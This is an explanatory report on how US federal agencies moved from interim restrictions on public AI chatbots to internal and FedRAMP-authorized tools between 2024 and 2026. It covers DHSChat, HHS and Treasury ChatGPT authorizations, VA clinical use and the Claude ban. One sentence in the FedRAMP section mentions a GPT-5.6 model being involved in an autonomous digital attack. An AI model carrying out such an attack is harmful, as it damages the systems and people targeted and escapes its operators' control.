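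The DHS inspector general reviewed the department's governance of AI in early 2025. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement. The department had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy, and its controls on privacy and civil rights were inadequate. DHS agreed with all the findings.

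The inspector general's privacy findings matter most for the chatbots. A privacy impact assessment describes risks and planned safeguards, while a privacy compliance review checks whether a program follows the law and the department's policies. The Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying the reviews it needed to do or seeing them through, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, including some on generative AI tools. Yet DHS had said in its privacy impact assessment PIA-097 that the Privacy Office would use the conditional stage to assess whether the tools needed further privacy rules. The inspector general blamed the weak monitoring on a shortage of resources.

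Biometric Update also reports that the review criticized the conditional approval process itself, because DHS had a framework for judging tools' accuracy, security and privacy but too little oversight afterwards. The outlet's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* goes further, describing the process as lacking rigorous criteria and relying on vendors' self-assessments. If that is right, DHS lacked the outside testing that makes vendors' security claims credible under FedRAMP. But this description is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from the inspector general, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about incomplete reviews.

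Self-assessment would also matter less for public information than for internal drafts. The lack of follow-up is more worrying, because the scheme depended on employees keeping nonpublic information out of their prompts.

### DHSChat and the end of the approvals

On 17 December 2024 DHS launched DHSChat, an internal chatbot that accepts nonpublic information. Boyce (2024), in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, announced that DHSChat was open to all of the roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and to selected pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies. He wrote that it used the same AI technology as the commercial tools, but DHS had built it internally and ran it "within a secure environment". Staff could use it to summarize documents, write code and do repetitive work such as data entry.

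With access to DHSChat, the border officer could now get help with the draft reply to the auditors, but would still have to check the answer.

For about five months, DHS had both an internal chatbot and a list of approved public ones, until a DHS memo withdrew the approvals in May 2025. In June, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told Coast Guard members that they must immediately stop using commercial generative AI for work and cancel any subscriptions, which suggests that some people had been paying for the tools.

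Murray attributes the change to the new DHS policy and contrasts commercial tools with federal ones, which she describes as secure for sensitive information. DHSChat had also just opened to the whole Coast Guard. Security and the arrival of a replacement are the most likely reasons for the withdrawal, but they do not fully explain it. The old policy had never allowed sensitive information in the commercial tools, and summarizing a published report does not obviously require a secure replacement. That same month, FedRAMP was drafting guidance that put this kind of use outside its program.

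The Coast Guard is a military service as well as part of DHS, so its members could choose from three government chatbots. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* sets out what each could hold:

| Tool | Owner | Nonpublic information allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DHSChat | DHS | Controlled unclassified information without special designations, "for official use only" material, personal data, law enforcement and transportation security information |
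| CamoGPT | Army | Controlled unclassified information, "for official use only" material |
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | Controlled unclassified information, "for official use only" material |

DHSChat allowed the widest range of information. Users could upload up to 20 documents and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. Murray warned users to check for invented facts, faulty reasoning, broken code and citations to nonexistent sources.

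In December 2025 the Coast Guard added GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat to its permitted tools, according to its *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). The Air Force then gave NIPRGPT's users three weeks to move their data and work elsewhere, according to DefenseScoop. By July 2026 the Coast Guard permitted GenAI.mil, DHSChat and Copilot Chat. MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026) is a little confusing, because it calls DHSChat "mandatory" for sensitive data and then lists all three tools as approved for controlled unclassified information.

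DHS also made exceptions to the withdrawal. One allowed Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to use ChatGPT temporarily in the summer of 2025. Hansen's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* cites a Politico report that Gottumukkala uploaded sensitive but unclassified material to the public version and set off several automated security warnings. CISA said his use was limited and took place "with DHS controls in place". It said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August.

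If Politico's account is correct, the controls detected the uploads but did not prevent all of them. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) requested a copy of every document Gottumukkala had uploaded and the reasons for his exception, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

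## How authorized tools replaced the interim policies, 2024 to 2026

An agency that wanted staff to use a chatbot with nonpublic information could build one on a cloud service that FedRAMP had already authorized, issue its own authorization to operate (ATO) for a commercial product, or wait for FedRAMP to authorize that product. By 2026, agencies had used all three approaches to give staff access to chatbots.

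### Growth and delay in the GAO study

Eleven federal agencies reported 282 generative AI uses in 2024, up from 32 in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Their reported AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110. GAO took these figures from the lists of AI uses that the agencies sent to OMB. It also asked officials at 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI uses what difficulties they faced. These were the same 11 agencies and the Defense Department, which is exempt from sending OMB a list.

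These figures count projects, not users, and many were only plans. For 84 of the 282, an agency had done little more than record a need and a purpose, and another 75 were still in acquisition or development. Agencies compile the lists themselves, and GAO found some quality problems in them. The rise is too large for those problems to explain, but fewer than half of the 2024 projects had reached testing or use.

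Officials at three of 12 agencies told GAO that they had waited longer for commercial generative AI products because of the time FedRAMP authorizations took. The three were NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA, which houses FedRAMP. This is the officials' account, not a measurement of the delay. Eight agencies reported trouble getting technical resources such as computing power, and seven reported trouble with funding. GAO adds that delays can grow when a vendor does not know federal procurement rules, which was probably true of young AI companies selling to the government for the first time.

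### Social Security's internal chatbot

In April 2025, the Social Security Administration, which had blocked third-party tools by late 2023, introduced an internal chatbot called Agency Support Companion that used an OpenAI model. Staff had to watch a four-minute video before they could use it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees*. The State Department and GSA had already launched similar tools, and DHS had DHSChat.

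The agency logged all conversations, and the chatbot did not learn from them, so officials had more control than they had ever had over personal ChatGPT accounts. They still told staff not to enter personally identifiable information, which makes up much of what the agency handles, so an employee could ask for help rewording a memo but not for a summary of a claimant's medical file.

The agency also had not tested the chatbot on questions about Social Security. It instructed employees to check the chatbot's answers, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a think tank, worried that planned cuts of 7,000 staff would push the agency toward using AI tools before properly evaluating them.

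### ATOs for ChatGPT before FedRAMP's

Health and Human Services (HHS) authorized ChatGPT more than four months before FedRAMP did. In a privacy assessment, HHS (2025) gave 29 August 2025 as the actual or planned date of its own authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP certified ChatGPT on 9 January 2026, according to its public marketplace.

The Treasury may have been even earlier. Its *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) records an ATO on 29 May 2025. But ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, is one part of a larger Treasury system, and the department could have added it after that date.

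HHS staff were to log in at the ordinary ChatGPT web address with their department credentials. The rules barred them from entering:

- personal or health information;
- financial or procurement-sensitive information;
- classified or controlled unclassified information;
- internal deliberations and material from before a decision;
- sensitive operational or technical information;
- nonpublic information about the workforce.

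This list excludes most nonpublic information, so in practice HHS staff with an authorized tool could do little more than DHS staff could with conditionally approved tools in 2023. Neither group, for example, could use the tools on an unpublished draft regulation.

HHS also wrote that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". If that is true, HHS had accepted the risk that led GSA and the National Archives to block public chatbots. The statement may be a mistake, because it contradicts both OpenAI's default for business customers and the Treasury's account of ChatGPT Enterprise. Parts of the HHS form also describe the administrators of another tool, HHSGPT. Reviewers nevertheless approved the form with that statement in it, at four stages over two days.

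### Faster reviews and different evidence

FedRAMP had tried to speed up AI reviews in 2024 with a framework that moved emerging technologies up its queue. It went further on 18 August 2025, when FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to meet five criteria:

- It had features for large organizations, such as single sign-on and different levels of access for different staff.
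- The vendor guaranteed that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.
- At least five large agencies wanted it, or the government's Chief Information Officers Council had recommended it.
- Agencies could buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing program.
- The vendor could meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a new review process, within two months.

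The second criterion addressed the fear of leaks through training. None of the five concerned the accuracy of answers.

GSA had announced 20x in March 2025. Under the older process, vendors described each security control in writing and an outside firm tested it. 20x relies more on automated checks and on Key Security Indicators, which are measures of security outcomes. For example, a vendor might once have written that its administrators use multifactor login. Under 20x, it might supply a repeatable check of whether every administrator account has it turned on. OpenAI (2026) says that the process did not require "choosing between speed and rigor", though a company that had just passed it would probably say that. Automated checks make it easier to notice when a vendor's security slips, but only in the things they measure.

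FedRAMP's marketplace also lists ChatGPT's certification under the "Program" path rather than the "Agency" path, so no agency had to sponsor it first.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the priority list. OpenAI planned to finish a Low authorization by early November 2025, but the certification came two months later. It was presumably at the Low level, because OpenAI did not announce a Moderate authorization until 27 April 2026. By then ChatGPT had been public for almost three and a half years.

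According to OpenAI's help page, the FedRAMP version launched without some of the commercial version's features. The Energy Department had already complained about this drawback in other government cloud products. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.6 had become available to agencies through the authorized service, weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The service's FedRAMP authorization did not cover the model's behavior.

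### M-25-21 and the old restrictions

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had advised agencies against general bans on generative AI. In April, OMB replaced its 2024 AI memo, M-24-10, with M-25-21. According to GAO, the new memo requires each agency to develop a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, with safeguards and oversight. An agency could no longer meet that requirement with only a temporary notice about ChatGPT.

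The limits in the interim policies often outlasted the policies. GSA's 2023 letter was due to expire in June 2024, but a year later GAO found that GSA still limited commercial generative AI to publicly available information. VA still prohibited staff from using public web-based tools with sensitive VA data. All 12 agencies GAO studied restricted generative AI in some way. GAO's account was already slightly out of date, because it described DHS as allowing commercial tools with public information, and DHS had withdrawn its approvals in May 2025.

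It is less clear whether the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Energy Department and the National Archives formally lifted their restrictions. Energy told GAO that it had guidelines on appropriate use and a reference guide to the risks. USDA was allowed to use an enterprise version of Perplexity, an AI search tool, in late 2026, but this does not show that it had dropped its 2023 ban on public tools.

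### Limits inside approved tools

Interior replaced its earlier guidance with a department-wide policy on 18 February 2026. McMaster's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* bases the rules on a "trust boundary", a protected environment that controls who can reach the data inside it. Staff may use sensitive data only with tools that run inside an approved boundary. Sensitive data includes personal information, procurement material, controlled unclassified information and anything "pre-decisional".

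Interior employees may use public chatbots with non-sensitive data, including through free personal accounts. McMaster recommends the approved tools but does not require them. DHS had taken the opposite approach in 2025.

Whether a tool stays inside the boundary can depend on which mode an employee uses. McMaster distinguishes "work" modes, which can draw on an employee's email and files, from "web" modes, which send data from the prompt over public networks to search the internet. A work mode may handle sensitive data once the department has authorized and configured it, but a web mode may not. An Interior analyst could therefore use an approved tool's work mode to shorten an unpublished draft regulation, but would break the rules by using its web mode to compare the draft with news coverage.

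The Treasury allows its staff to use ChatGPT Enterprise on "all but the highest sensitivity data sets", which is much broader than the HHS list. Its safeguards are also more detailed:

- Staff must take a course and accept a user agreement before they get access.
- The system deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days.
- The system sends prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to the Treasury's security operations center.
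- Employees should consult a privacy officer and a lawyer before using ChatGPT to process personal data.

Some of these uses, such as comparing personal records on a large scale or helping to make decisions about people, may need a separate privacy assessment. The department also identifies a risk that users will still enter restricted information, including classified information. Monitoring helps officials find such a prompt, but only after the employee has sent it.

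### Clinical notes at Veterans Affairs

VA provides two general chat tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians used them by analyzing 135 prompts that employees had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The sample does not show how often clinicians used the tools, and VA had no way to measure this.

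M-25-21 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health or safety. VA classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment and monitor it afterwards. VA did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts were for similar work.

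VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes something new. FedRAMP's 2025 draft guidance also used the comparison. It works reasonably well for deciding whether a vendor is holding data on an agency's behalf, but poorly for deciding whether a doctor can rely on a chatbot's summary of a patient's history.

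To show the danger, the inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent. The study classed 44 percent of those hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of sentences with relevant clinical information. These figures are not error rates for VA's own tools.

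The inspector general searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The tools may have caused no harm, or an AI error could easily have been filed under another heading, because VA had no AI category in the system and no way to identify notes that a chatbot had helped write. VA agreed, in one case only in principle, to define which clinical uses are allowed, consider further safeguards and track AI-related risks, with a target date of April 2027.

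(The inspector general's team had itself used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. It used prompts that it had tested and standardized, and then checked the output against the originals.)

### Which chat products agencies could use in late 2026

By November 2026, several well-known AI companies had a FedRAMP certification (the new name for an authorization) or had begun to seek one. The table's sources are Will, FedRAMP's marketplace and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*.

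| Company | Product | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | Pilot 20x certification, Class C (similar to moderate) |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Pilot 20x certification, Class B (similar to low) |
| Perplexity | Perplexity Enterprise | Full 20x certification, Class C |
| Anthropic | At least one product | Had begun the certification process |

The pilot certifications predate the rules FedRAMP published in summer 2026. Perplexity was the first company to earn Class C under those rules, and nearly 100 more products had started the process. The marketplace showed only one agency authorization for ChatGPT and two for Gemini, but FedRAMP said it lacked data on how widely agencies were using the pilot products.

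Price had also become less of an obstacle, at least for a while. Under GSA's OneGov purchasing program, Anthropic had offered Claude for $1 per agency for a year. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that OpenAI's new agreement charges by usage.

### The ban on Claude

HHS gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 and turned it off about three months later because of a dispute unrelated to FedRAMP. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government, and on 27 February 2026 he ordered every agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security.

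Agencies acted quickly. FedScoop reported that HHS had told staff it was "disabling enterprise Claude", and that other agencies, including the Treasury, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management, had stopped using Anthropic's tools or planned to. GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule and from USAi, its AI platform for agencies. A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March. GSA then reversed both removals and offered Anthropic's models in its internal chatbot, GSA Chat.

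The court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She also noted that the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

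In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The panel was divided, and its decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

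The appeals court's decision concerned the Pentagon and does not appear to have revived the government-wide ban, so civilian agencies may use Claude again but are not required to. They still need an ATO for any system that handles nonpublic information. While Anthropic's own FedRAMP certification is pending, they can use its models through GSA's USAi platform.
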